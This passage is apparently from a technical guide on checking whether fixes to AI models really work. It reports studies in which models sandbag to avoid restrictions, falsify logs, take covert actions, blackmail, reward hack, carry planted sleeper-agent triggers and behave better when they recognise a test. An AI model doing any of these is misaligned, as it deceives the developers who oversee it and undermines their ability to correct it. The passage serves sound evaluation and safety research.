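*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a similar tool for images. A user describes a topic, such as "banana on kitchen countertop", and AdaVision finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion. The user marks the ones the model gets wrong, and AdaVision then searches for pictures that both match the description and resemble those failures.

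Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a strong image classifier on 20 pictures from each of 30 topics in which it often failed. They also fine-tuned a copy on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same objects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test pictures | Original | Fine-tuned on ordinary pictures | Fine-tuned on AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the 30 topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
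| The same topics, from a Google search | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 19 control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, the original test set | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

The copy trained on ordinary pictures serves as a sham repair, and it achieves more than half of the real repair's improvement on new pictures of the repaired topics. The real repair's closed fraction is 0.68 when measured against the original classifier but 0.50 when measured against the sham.

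Gao and colleagues left the control topics out of the repair and used them to test for one kind of over-correction. The original classifier often mistook a lemon next to a cup of tea for consommé, a clear soup. A repair could fix this by making the classifier less likely to recognize real consommé, so they included consommé as a control topic. They also included microwaves in kitchens and witches with cauldrons, because the classifier had confused those scenes with bananas and brooms. Accuracy on the control topics did not fall.

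This is a good way to use knowledge of a repair, but it checks only for damage the researchers thought of. Gao and colleagues did one round of testing and repair and did not use AdaVision to search the repaired classifier. Their results show that the repair generalized to new pictures of the same topics, but can't show which new topics the repaired classifier fails on.

The longest series of alternating rounds comes from Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Crowd workers wrote sentences about ten short passages, and a model had to decide whether each sentence followed from its passage. There were 20 rounds of 550 sentences in each of three groups:

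- In the dynamic group, workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.
- In the static group, workers tried to fool the original model throughout.
- In the third group, workers wrote sentences without seeing any model's answers.

The share of sentences that fooled the model fell over time in the dynamic group and stayed roughly constant in the static group. The static group is a control, equivalent to searching the original model again. Without it, the decline could have meant that workers were running out of ideas. Workers in the dynamic group in fact wrote increasingly complex sentences as the model improved.

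To test whether the model had improved, Wallace and colleagues used 979 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool a particular model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic group's sentences made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the third group's. Over the first four rounds, though, the third group's sentences had given the best results. At the end, the best retrained model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people.

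These results all came from the same ten passages. On sentence pairs from other sources, the models from all three groups did about as well as the original. So when searchers find failures less often over many rounds, the model can have really improved, but only on the material they worked on.

### Automated auditors

Language models can now run the whole search, including the conversations and the scoring. Chen and colleagues audited their repairs with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that works this way. An evaluator gives Petri a short instruction in ordinary language, such as "test whether the assistant gives in to experts when it edits a report". A language model called the auditor turns this into a scenario by writing the background instructions and the user's messages, and it simulates the results of any tools the tested model calls. The auditor reads each reply before choosing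 its next step, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A second model, the judge, scores the finished conversation.

The auditor adapts to the model's responses, so it can find weak points that a repair has moved. A fair comparison of the original and repaired models still requires the same auditor, instructions and number of conversations for each. The instructions also limit the search, since an auditor instructed only about chat is unlikely to test the model on documents.

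The judge can miss failures for several reasons. It scores only the behavior the auditor provoked, so a good score may mean the auditor was weak. It may lack the information to detect a mistake, for example when the assistant endorses a false claim about an obscure building material and the judge also treats the claim as true. And if it scores one conversation at a time, it can't detect that the assistant accepted a claim from an engineer and rejected the same claim from a baker.

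A judge that misses the same share of failures in both models does not change the closed fraction, because it lowers the "before" and "after" rates by the same proportion. But a repair that makes failures harder to recognize can inflate it. Suppose the original and repaired assistants each fail in 30 conversations, but the repaired one is more polite and hedges more. If the judge catches 80% of the original's failures and 50% of the repaired one's, it reports 24 and 15. The apparent closed fraction is 0.375, although the repair removed no failures.

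To check the judge's accuracy on both models, people should read a random sample of each model's conversations, including those the judge scored as harmless. Reading only the flagged conversations would reveal the judge's false alarms but not the failures it missed. Evaluators can also add conversations with known failures, written in each model's style, to the set the judge scores and count how many it flags.

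### Repairs that cause new failures

A model may rely on several surface cues, and stopping it from using one can make it rely more on the others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports this in image classifiers. For example, a classifier may use both the background and a nearby object to identify a car. If training stops it from using the background, it may rely more on the object. A test that varied only the background would show a successful repair and would not detect the increased reliance on the object.

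Evaluators can rarely count all the failures that a repair causes, because they can't test every input. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) could count them all for very small models with very few possible inputs. A Transformer Program is a neural network whose restricted design lets researchers convert what it has learned into readable Python code.

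One task was to count how often each value occurs in a short list. A program answered every list in its sampled test set correctly but failed on a list of seven 4s. It counted seven 4s but answered "six" because it had no way to output "seven", which was never an answer in its training data.

Lee and colleagues then checked another model with the same design on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42, each with a value that appeared six or seven times. A random sample of 2,000 lists would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. The researchers added training examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times with different random seeds. None of the retrained models failed on any list.

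They tried the same kind of repair on models that sort lists. They wanted to remove failures on lists of six identical values, such as a model changing the first of six 3s to a 1. The task uses five symbols, so there are only five such lists. After retraining with more examples of repeated values, the models from all five seeds sorted all five lists correctly, so the repair would have passed a test on the known failures.

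The check on all 19,530 possible lists showed that the repair had made the models worse:

| Training data | Failures for each of the five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| With more repeated values | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| Varied original data plus difficult examples | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |

Failures rose for every seed, and the closed fraction over all lists was about −3.3. But average accuracy fell only from 99.94% to 99.76%, which a small random test would probably miss.

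Lee and colleagues suspected that the repeated examples had crowded out other training lists, so they kept a varied set of ordinary lists and added the difficult ones. The last row shows the results. The median number of failures fell from nine to two, and one seed had none, but another had 68. When they increased the share of difficult examples, the seed that had been perfect failed on 14 lists. The perfect model was the best of about 30 attempts, so although it is correct on these lists, it isn't evidence that the repair is reliable.

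Nobody can check a language model this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens. Lee and colleagues ran into limits even with their tiny models. For another counting task, a program that searches for errors by logical reasoning took about 100 minutes for one input length and did not finish the next length in eight hours, so they had to run the model on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead.

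Evaluators can still check every case in a small, well-defined part of the input space. For the invented assistant, they could combine 40 professions, 150 claims in true and false versions, and two settings (chat messages and uploaded documents) into a grid of 24,000 prompts. Running the grid on the original and repaired models would show which of these professions and claims the repair had helped or harmed, provided that evaluators repeated each prompt enough times to account for random variation in the responses. A searcher could then spend the remaining effort on inputs outside the grid.

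## Repairs that hold only where the situation resembles the test

A search can cover thousands of inputs that all come from one kind of setting. Suppose that evaluators test the invented assistant on chat messages, uploaded documents and code comments, and hold out whole families of each. In every test, the false claim appears in a short conversation that contains little else. A company then gives the assistant jobs that last for hours, with false claims scattered among hundreds of ordinary files. The repair could have a closed fraction of 0.9 on every held-out family and still do nothing for the company if it works only in short conversations with little other content.

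A result like this has two main explanations. The repair data may have covered only one kind of setting, so the model learned the right behavior only there. Or the model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for this recognition, whether or not the model states it.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. A model's behavior may depend on features of a test incidentally, because the model generalizes poorly, or strategically, because it pursues different objectives in different contexts. Both can produce the same behavior within the evaluation, so developers can't use its scores to tell them apart. The difference matters because training in the missing setting may fix poor generalization, but may only lead a strategic model to treat more situations as tests.

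### Safety training that covered only chat

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how training scored their work. The models also became more broadly misaligned, which the researchers tried to repair with safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests (a closed fraction of 1) but left up to 70% of it on agentic ones (a closed fraction as low as 0.3).

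This pattern probably arose because the safety training did not include agentic work. Kutasov and colleagues largely explain the blackmail by Claude 4 models the same way. A general ability to recognize tests would not explain the pattern, because the agentic tasks were tests too and the models failed them.

Testing in both settings reveals a difference this large, but the feature that determines whether a repair holds can be much smaller. Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to mix harmless conversations into the training data. The researchers tested the resulting models on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python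 code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and share of insecure code in its training data | Plain questions | With the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure training examples. In another experiment, the training recipes contained poison only if the dish contained fish. One resulting model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

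Repairing the model afterwards worked much better than mixing. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the plain questions and to 0.41% with the formatting instruction, which is about ten times the rate on the plain questions but still small.

These were small fine-tuning experiments, and the researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data. Someone without that knowledge probably wouldn't guess that a fishing trip mattered. Developers who know which data caused a failure can do the same by rewriting their ordinary tests in the style of that data and rerunning them on the repaired model.

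### Planted triggers

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. Adversarial training removed the behavior on the prompts that the search had found, but not under its real trigger. Evaluators who repeated the search would have concluded that the repair had worked.

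*Sleeper Agents* studied a planted behavior, and a model trained to respond to one exact trigger may keep that response more firmly than a model whose failure arose by accident. Dubiński and colleagues' results partly address this concern, since their models learned to respond to fish and code formatting, which no one had designed as triggers. However, further training removed most of the accidental behavior in their repair experiment. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a hidden failure can survive a repair and a search, but not how often ordinary failures do.

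Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which training in one setting makes another setting worse. They took multiple-choice questions from a school science benchmark and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They then fine-tuned a small Gemma model on an equal mixture of two patterns of behavior:

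- "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B.
- "Bob" refuses under label A and answers correctly under label B.

Each answer began with one of these names, so the researchers could see which pattern the model was following. After this stage, the model followed each pattern about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers under label A only.

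| Label on the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trained) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| B (not trained) | 0.40 | 0 | −0.67 |

The model had learned to act as Alice every time. The questions were identical under both labels, so it could still answer them. Training on label B instead made the model act as Bob and refuse everything under label A.

A simple formula explains why. Suppose the model follows pattern i with weight wᵢ, and that pattern earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training questions. The model's overall average reward is r̄ = Σwᵢrᵢ. Barzdukas and colleagues give each pattern an adjustable score ηᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σexp(ηⱼ). Training that follows the gradient of the average reward changes each score at the rate

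dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Patterns with above-average rewards gain weight, and the weight of every pattern with less than the maximum reward eventually fades to zero. The formula does not include rewards under the other label, so they do not affect which pattern wins.

If several patterns tie for the highest reward, training increases the lead of the one that started with the most weight. This could happen with the invented assistant if all the repair data are short chats. Checking every claim and checking claims only in short chats would then earn the same reward, so training would favor whichever habit was stronger at the start.

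In a larger version with six labels, training on three of them raised accuracy on those three to about 60% and reduced it to zero on the others. In a third version, the labels were years. Training on questions marked 2025 and then 2026 fixed each year in turn, but the model still refused every question marked 2027. A team that tested each repair only on the year it targeted would have judged both repairs successful.

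These results depend on how Barzdukas and colleagues built the models. No pattern produced answers under both A and B, and none produced answers to questions marked 2027, so there was no good general habit for training to select. The labels were also far more obvious than most real differences between settings. The researchers got the same result with two different question sets in place of the labels, and with other models of up to 27 billion weights. They present the construction as proof that such failures can occur, not as a model of how those failures arise naturally.

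### The anti-scheming study

The AI evaluation organization Apollo Research provides the most detailed evidence on test recognition in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), its account of a study it carried out with OpenAI. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The study measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

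The repair used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read a written specification and reason about it before acting. The specification used here prohibited covert actions and deception, and required the model to refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of situations where a model could benefit from secretly breaking rules.

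They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, covering other kinds of misconduct such as sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), different researchers built the test environments independently, using different methods from those used for the training environments.

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
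|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions an evaluation | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Both models achieve an excellent closed fraction of 0.97 on held-out families. But the repaired models also mentioned more often that someone might be evaluating them.

To test whether reasoning about evaluation affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about evaluation and decreased when they inserted it. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the edits changed the reasoning directly. It establishes that reasoning about a test makes o3 behave better on average, but not how much of the repair's improvement came from that reasoning.

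If both rows of the table describe the same samples, the published rates give a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement stated awareness could explain. Suppose that every sample from the repaired models that mentioned an evaluation would otherwise have contained a covert action. The covert action rate for o3 would then have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%, and the closed fraction would have been 0.62. For o4-mini, the rate would have been 5.8% and the closed fraction 0.33. Even in this extreme case, stated awareness does not explain the whole improvement. The calculation can't account for awareness that the models did not state.

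The repair had a smaller effect in a setting closer to ordinary use. An internal OpenAI test measures deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. The deception rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a closed fraction of 0.55. OpenAI warns that it measured this differently from the covert actions, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. It suggests evaluation awareness as one possible reason for the smaller effect. Narrow training is another, since secretly breaking a rule in an artificial scenario is quite different from overstating progress in a chat.

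Awareness also increased in a separate reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve capabilities, where the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Evaluators therefore need to compare the real repair with a sham repair, which is a similar amount of unrelated training, before they attribute an increase in awareness to the real one.

The researchers also tested the repair on a failure they had planted. They trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This second training largely suppressed the goal, but a further search still found cases where the model acted on it. The researchers did not make this model resist the training, so it may have been easier to repair than a model that does resist.

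### Awareness that models do not state

A fall in stated awareness after a repair is also hard to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a broader category they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might reward, grade or monitor the model, whether or not the model concludes that it is in a test. They compared a version of o3 from late in its capabilities training with the released version, which had also received alignment training.

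| Environment | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The first row looks like a very successful repair, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the intended reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about grading. In the second row, metagaming and misconduct rose together, so thinking about oversight does not always improve behavior. A model may guess wrongly what the graders want, or it may want to avoid the consequences of a good score, which in this environment included losing capabilities.

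Reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. This rate is not directly comparable with the rates from the tests, but it suggests that reasoning about grading is common to many tests and mostly absent from deployment.

Researchers can also look inside a model for awareness of being tested that its output doesn't mention. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six openly available models with a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity that estimates whether a prompt looks like a test. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested an evaluation or real use, then applied it to real chats and to questions from an honesty benchmark.

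At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a real chat and a benchmark question in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a judge found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of the models' answers to the benchmark questions. The probe also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Its correlation with such mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the highest correlation from random directions in the model's internal activity.

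If a model rarely says it is being tested, that is therefore poor evidence that it does not distinguish tests from real use. The probe is not reliable on its own either, because the benchmark questions also differed from the real chats in topic, style and length, and the probe may have responded partly to those differences. A model can also represent the distinction internally without acting on it. Heidari and colleagues say their results do not establish that the models change their behavior strategically.

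### Prompts from real use

The best way to avoid features that only tests have is to start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent user messages, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counts the replies that contain misbehavior, to forecast how common it will be after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same grader on its real conversations.

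They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Prompts from traditional evaluations were identified as tests far more often than real conversations were, while simulated conversations were identified as tests about as often as real ones. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release.

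The simulation was less accurate about the rates themselves. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a kind of reward hacking that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous release, although it usually did better where a rate had changed a lot. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved unrealistically.

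To test a repair, evaluators can run the original and repaired models on the same real conversations and compare their failure rates. Many flaws in the simulation will then affect both models, though not always equally. Evaluators should also use the tools and surrounding software that users will have, since *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that evidence about a model alone does not support claims about the whole system.

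A sample of real use can also have gaps. Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with file attachments. If the invented assistant's developers did the same, they would miss the uploaded documents, where their repair does worst. Conversations collected before a release also can't cover uses that the new model will make possible. Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that the public WildChat collection still gave informative, though weaker, forecasts.

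### Matched test-like and realistic versions

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real conversations, so evaluators have to invent scenarios, but they can measure how realistic those scenarios are. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute took records of its staff using the coding agent Claude Code. A language model summarized each task, and the researchers reran the tasks in a simulation built on the auditing tool Petri.

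Models then saw one real and one simulated record and were asked which came from an evaluation. Most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time, so the simulation was close to real use for ordinary tasks. But when the simulation contained an opportunity to sabotage safety research, models could tell it from real use much more easily, often because the task was unusually sensitive.

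Souly and colleagues therefore separate awareness of being tested that is caused by the environment from awareness caused by the task. Awareness caused by the environment makes a test less valid, and developers can reduce it with better simulations. Awareness caused by the task may be unavoidable, but it does less harm if the model will meet the same sensitive tasks in real use, because it would be equally suspicious there.

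The measured rates of stated test awareness depend on how much of a model's reasoning the researchers could read. Mentions of a possible test appeared in 36.3% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on, and in 17.1% for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. None appeared for GPT-5, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so its zero is not comparable. The rates also include passing mentions in cases where the model went on to treat the task as real.

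To test a repair, evaluators can write a test-like and a realistic version of each scenario, then run both on the original and repaired models. Adding a note about a test to the realistic version creates a third version, which helps separate the two explanations. The table shows invented results for the assistant.

| Version of the scenario | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Closed fraction |
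|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like | 40% | 4% | 0.90 |
| Realistic | 40% | 24% | 0.40 |
| Realistic, with a note that this is a test | 40% | 6% | 0.85 |

The first two rows show that the repair depends on the setting. The third suggests that test recognition is the main reason, since adding the note, with nothing else in the scenario changed, reduces the repaired assistant's failures from 24% to 6%. The note makes no difference to the original assistant, so it does not simply make any model more careful. If the repaired assistant had still failed 24% of the time with the note, gaps in the repair data would have been the more likely explanation.

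The opposite note, which tells the model that it is talking to real users, is less useful. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told this still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%.

### Awareness before and after the repair

Evaluators should measure awareness of being tested in the original model, the repaired model and a sham repair, all on the same scenarios. If awareness rises only in the repaired model, part of its improvement may disappear in use. Comparing failure rates between samples that mention a test and samples that don't is not enough, because an artificial scenario may both look more like a test and put more pressure on the model to misbehave, which would hide any effect of awareness.

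Editing the model's reasoning, as in the anti-scheming study, avoids this problem but changes only what the model writes down. Evaluators with access to the weights can instead try steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Heidari and colleagues steered four models toward the pattern that their probe associated with tests. On a scale from 0 to 3, stated awareness rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Strong steering also made Qwen3-32B return some empty answers. An empty answer contains no misconduct and could be mistaken for a pass, so evaluators who use steering have to check that the model still does the task.

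## Sample sizes and rules for accepting a repair

In the last invented example, the repaired assistant failed on 24% of realistic scenarios and on 6% of the same scenarios with a note about a test. If evaluators ran only 17 scenarios, those figures would mean four failures against one, which could easily be chance. Evaluators therefore have to decide how many cases to run. Before they see any results, they also have to decide which ones would lead them to accept a repair.

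### Comparing versions on the same cases

Suppose evaluators run the original and repaired assistants on the same 200 held-out cases. The original passes 120 and the repaired version passes 142, a net gain of 22 cases, or 11 percentage points.

| | Repaired version passes | Repaired version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 112 | 8 |
| Original fails | 30 | 50 |

The two versions agree on 162 cases, which give no information about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 38. If the repair made no overall difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, like a coin toss. With b cases fixed and c broken, the test statistic is

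chi-squared = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 22² / 38 ≈ 12.7

without a continuity correction (a small adjustment for counts being whole numbers). A repair with no real effect would produce a value this large about once in 2,500 trials. If evaluators ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 200 cases, chi-squared would be only about 5.4, which chance produces about once in 50 trials.

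The same net gain is weaker evidence when more cases change in both directions:

| Cases fixed | Cases broken | Chi-squared | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 22.0 | 6.7 to 15.3 |
| 30 | 8 | 12.7 | 5.2 to 16.8 |
| 60 | 38 | 4.9 | 1.4 to 20.6 |

Evaluators can choose a sample size based on the share of cases they expect a repair to fix and the share they expect it to break. If they expect it to fix 15% and break 4%, about 120 cases give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If they expect it to fix 6% and break 2%, they need about 390 cases for the same chance.

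McNemar's test doesn't work on the discovery set. The original model failed every case there, so results can only change from fail to pass, and regression to the mean will produce some of those changes even without a repair.

The test also assumes that the cases are independent, but paraphrases of one prompt are not. A cautious alternative is to count each family once, as better or worse. If a repair improves all six families, the probability that all six would change in the same direction by chance is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. For five out of five, it is about 6%. With fewer than six families, this test can't reach the 5% level, however many cases each family contains.

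### What zero failures means

A repaired model may pass every case in a test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and the number of cases determines how far above. If the model fails on each case independently with probability p, it passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

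For larger values of n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Independent cases or families, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose the repaired assistant passes all 300 test cases, 50 from each of six families. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1%. But for a claim about new families, the sample size is six. Even if evaluators had drawn those six at random from all the relevant families, the upper bound on the share of families that fail would be about 39%.

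Both bounds depend on assumptions that are hard to satisfy. The first requires cases drawn independently from the population the claim is about, such as next month's conversations. Cases from a few templates don't meet this condition. The second requires a random sample of families, but evaluators usually test the families they have thought of. No formula can extend the result to families that had no chance of being sampled.

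The 1% bound also assumes that the test detects every failure. If a judge catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.25%. A family that passes on 50 cases could still have a failure rate of almost 6%, so the 39% applies only to families that fail often enough to be detected with 50 cases.

The same arithmetic applies to damage. To show that a repair breaks fewer than 1% of the cases that the original model handled correctly, evaluators need about 300 such cases with no new failures. If a rule rejects a repair only when the damage is statistically significant, a smaller test makes the repair more likely to pass. A safer rule sets a limit on the damage rate and accepts the repair only if the upper end of the rate's confidence interval is below that limit.

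### Choosing among candidate repairs

Developers usually build more than one repair. Suppose they try 20 that have no real effect, and the measured gains vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the 20 will appear to gain 5.6 points on average, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement at the 5% level.

A simple correction multiplies each p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the repair had no effect, by the number of candidate repairs. An exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for 30 fixes and eight new failures. The corrected value would be about 0.01 if that repair were the best of 20, which is still significant, but about 0.1 if it were the best of 200, which is unconvincing.

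The number of attempts isn't always obvious from a published result. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that modify a company's recommendation models. In 560 of 636 completed experiments, the new model ranked items more accurately than the baseline. But an experiment could include several rounds of changes and was scored by its best round, so some of the 560 may have beaten the baseline by luck.

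Correcting for the number of candidates isn't enough if developers use earlier scores to design later repairs. They learn a little about the held-out set from each score, even if they never see the cases. In an extreme example, a developer generates 100 sets of random answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, sees only each set's total score, and reverses all the answers in any set that scores below 50%. A majority vote across the 100 sets will then be right on about 71% of these questions, but on only 50% of new ones. Chen and colleagues' repair agents overfitted a benchmark in a similar way, using only scores.

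*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to slow this process. The method compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, developers see only the training result. Otherwise they see the held-out result with random noise added. This allows many more queries than an ordinary held-out set, though not an unlimited number.

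The more common remedy is to use separate data for each job:

| Data | Purpose | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Repair data | Building repairs | As often as developers like |
| Selection set | Choosing between candidates | Repeatedly, but its scores become too optimistic |
| Final set | Accepting or rejecting the chosen repair | Once |

For claims about new families, the final set must contain only held-out families. If the chosen repair fails the final test, developers can try again, but they need a new final set. Fixing the one case that failed and rerunning the same 300 cases would not justify a 1% bound.

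### EvalRx as a worked acceptance rule

EvalRx, the system from Liu and colleagues that tries less invasive repairs first, combines most of these precautions. It works as follows:

1. The system divides the labelled cases into an exploration split and a confirmation split before it looks for patterns.
2. It searches the exploration split for signals associated with failure, correcting for the number of tests.
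3. It writes one to three hypotheses about the cause and freezes them. Each specifies the affected cases, the expected direction of the effect, the test and the minimum effect.
4. It tests the hypotheses and classes each as supported, refuted or inconclusive.
5. It tries repairs on the exploration split, then freezes the best one together with a rule for success.
6. It compares this repair with the unchanged model on the same cases from the confirmation split.
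7. After accepting a repair, it audits the new version on fresh cases.

The acceptance rule multiplies four conditions, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false:

accept = [hypothesis supported] × [gain > δ] × [damage ≤ ρ] × [invasiveness ≤ L]

The developers set the minimum gain δ, the maximum damage ρ and the most invasive kind of repair allowed, L, in advance. If a repair fails any condition, the current model stays in place. Repairs that change the model's weights also need a person's approval.

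For the correction in step 2, EvalRx can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With nine tests and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 2 × 0.05/9, and so on. It then accepts every finding up to and including the last one that meets its threshold.

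In the chart-reading repair, the system made 26 measurements and tested nine signals. One, with a p-value of about one in a million, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. If the system chose the nine by looking at how they related to failures, the correction should have covered all 26 measurements, but this signal would still have been significant.

Across 12 combinations of model family and input type (text, images or audio), EvalRx raised accuracy by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points, with an average of 5.8. Accuracy improved in 30 of the 36 model-task pairs. These average gains are probably slightly too high, because keeping the old model whenever a repair fails confirmation means that unlucky results are recorded as zero gain while lucky gains are counted in full. Evaluating accepted repairs again on new cases would remove this bias.

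Liu and colleagues also give the changed cases for three repairs. The last three columns follow from their counts and accuracies.

| Repair | Fixed | Broken | Chi-squared | Right before the repair | Share of those broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reading, Gemma | 45 | 6 | 29.8 | 63 | 10% |
| Word sorting, Nemotron | 22 | 5 | 10.7 | 15 | 33% |
| Audio questions, Gemma | 30 | 8 | 12.7 | 55 | 15% |

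All three gains are much larger than chance would explain. But the word-sorting repair broke a third of the 15 answers that had been right, and with so few answers the true share is very uncertain. The audio repair would fail the acceptance rule despite its gain because none of its hypotheses was supported.

The confirmation split gives good evidence about new cases from the same benchmark, because the system did not use that split to find or choose the repair. It gives little evidence about new families, because both splits come from the same benchmarks. A word-sorting repair could pass confirmation and still fail if a user asked for the words in a table. Developers could test for this by putting whole families in the confirmation split instead of individual cases.

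The evidence for the diagnoses is also weaker than the evidence for the gains. EvalRx can reserve another split for testing hypotheses, but in these experiments Liu and colleagues tested each hypothesis on the same exploration cases that had suggested it. This makes it more likely that a coincidence will be accepted as a real pattern. They explain that they had too few examples of each failure to divide them further, and that with a small selection set, the ranking of repairs would have depended partly on luck. They would prefer a separate set if they had more data.

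The final audit remains untested, because each setting had at most one accepted repair, but its design addresses a real problem with successive repairs. A repair to a damaged version can easily beat that version and still be worse than an earlier one. In the longest-running setting Yang and colleagues studied, only seven of 77 follow-up experiments produced a model better than every comparable version before it. EvalRx compares each new version with both its predecessor and the original model, so that a series of small gains can't hide accumulated damage.

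### Estimating failures too rare to sample

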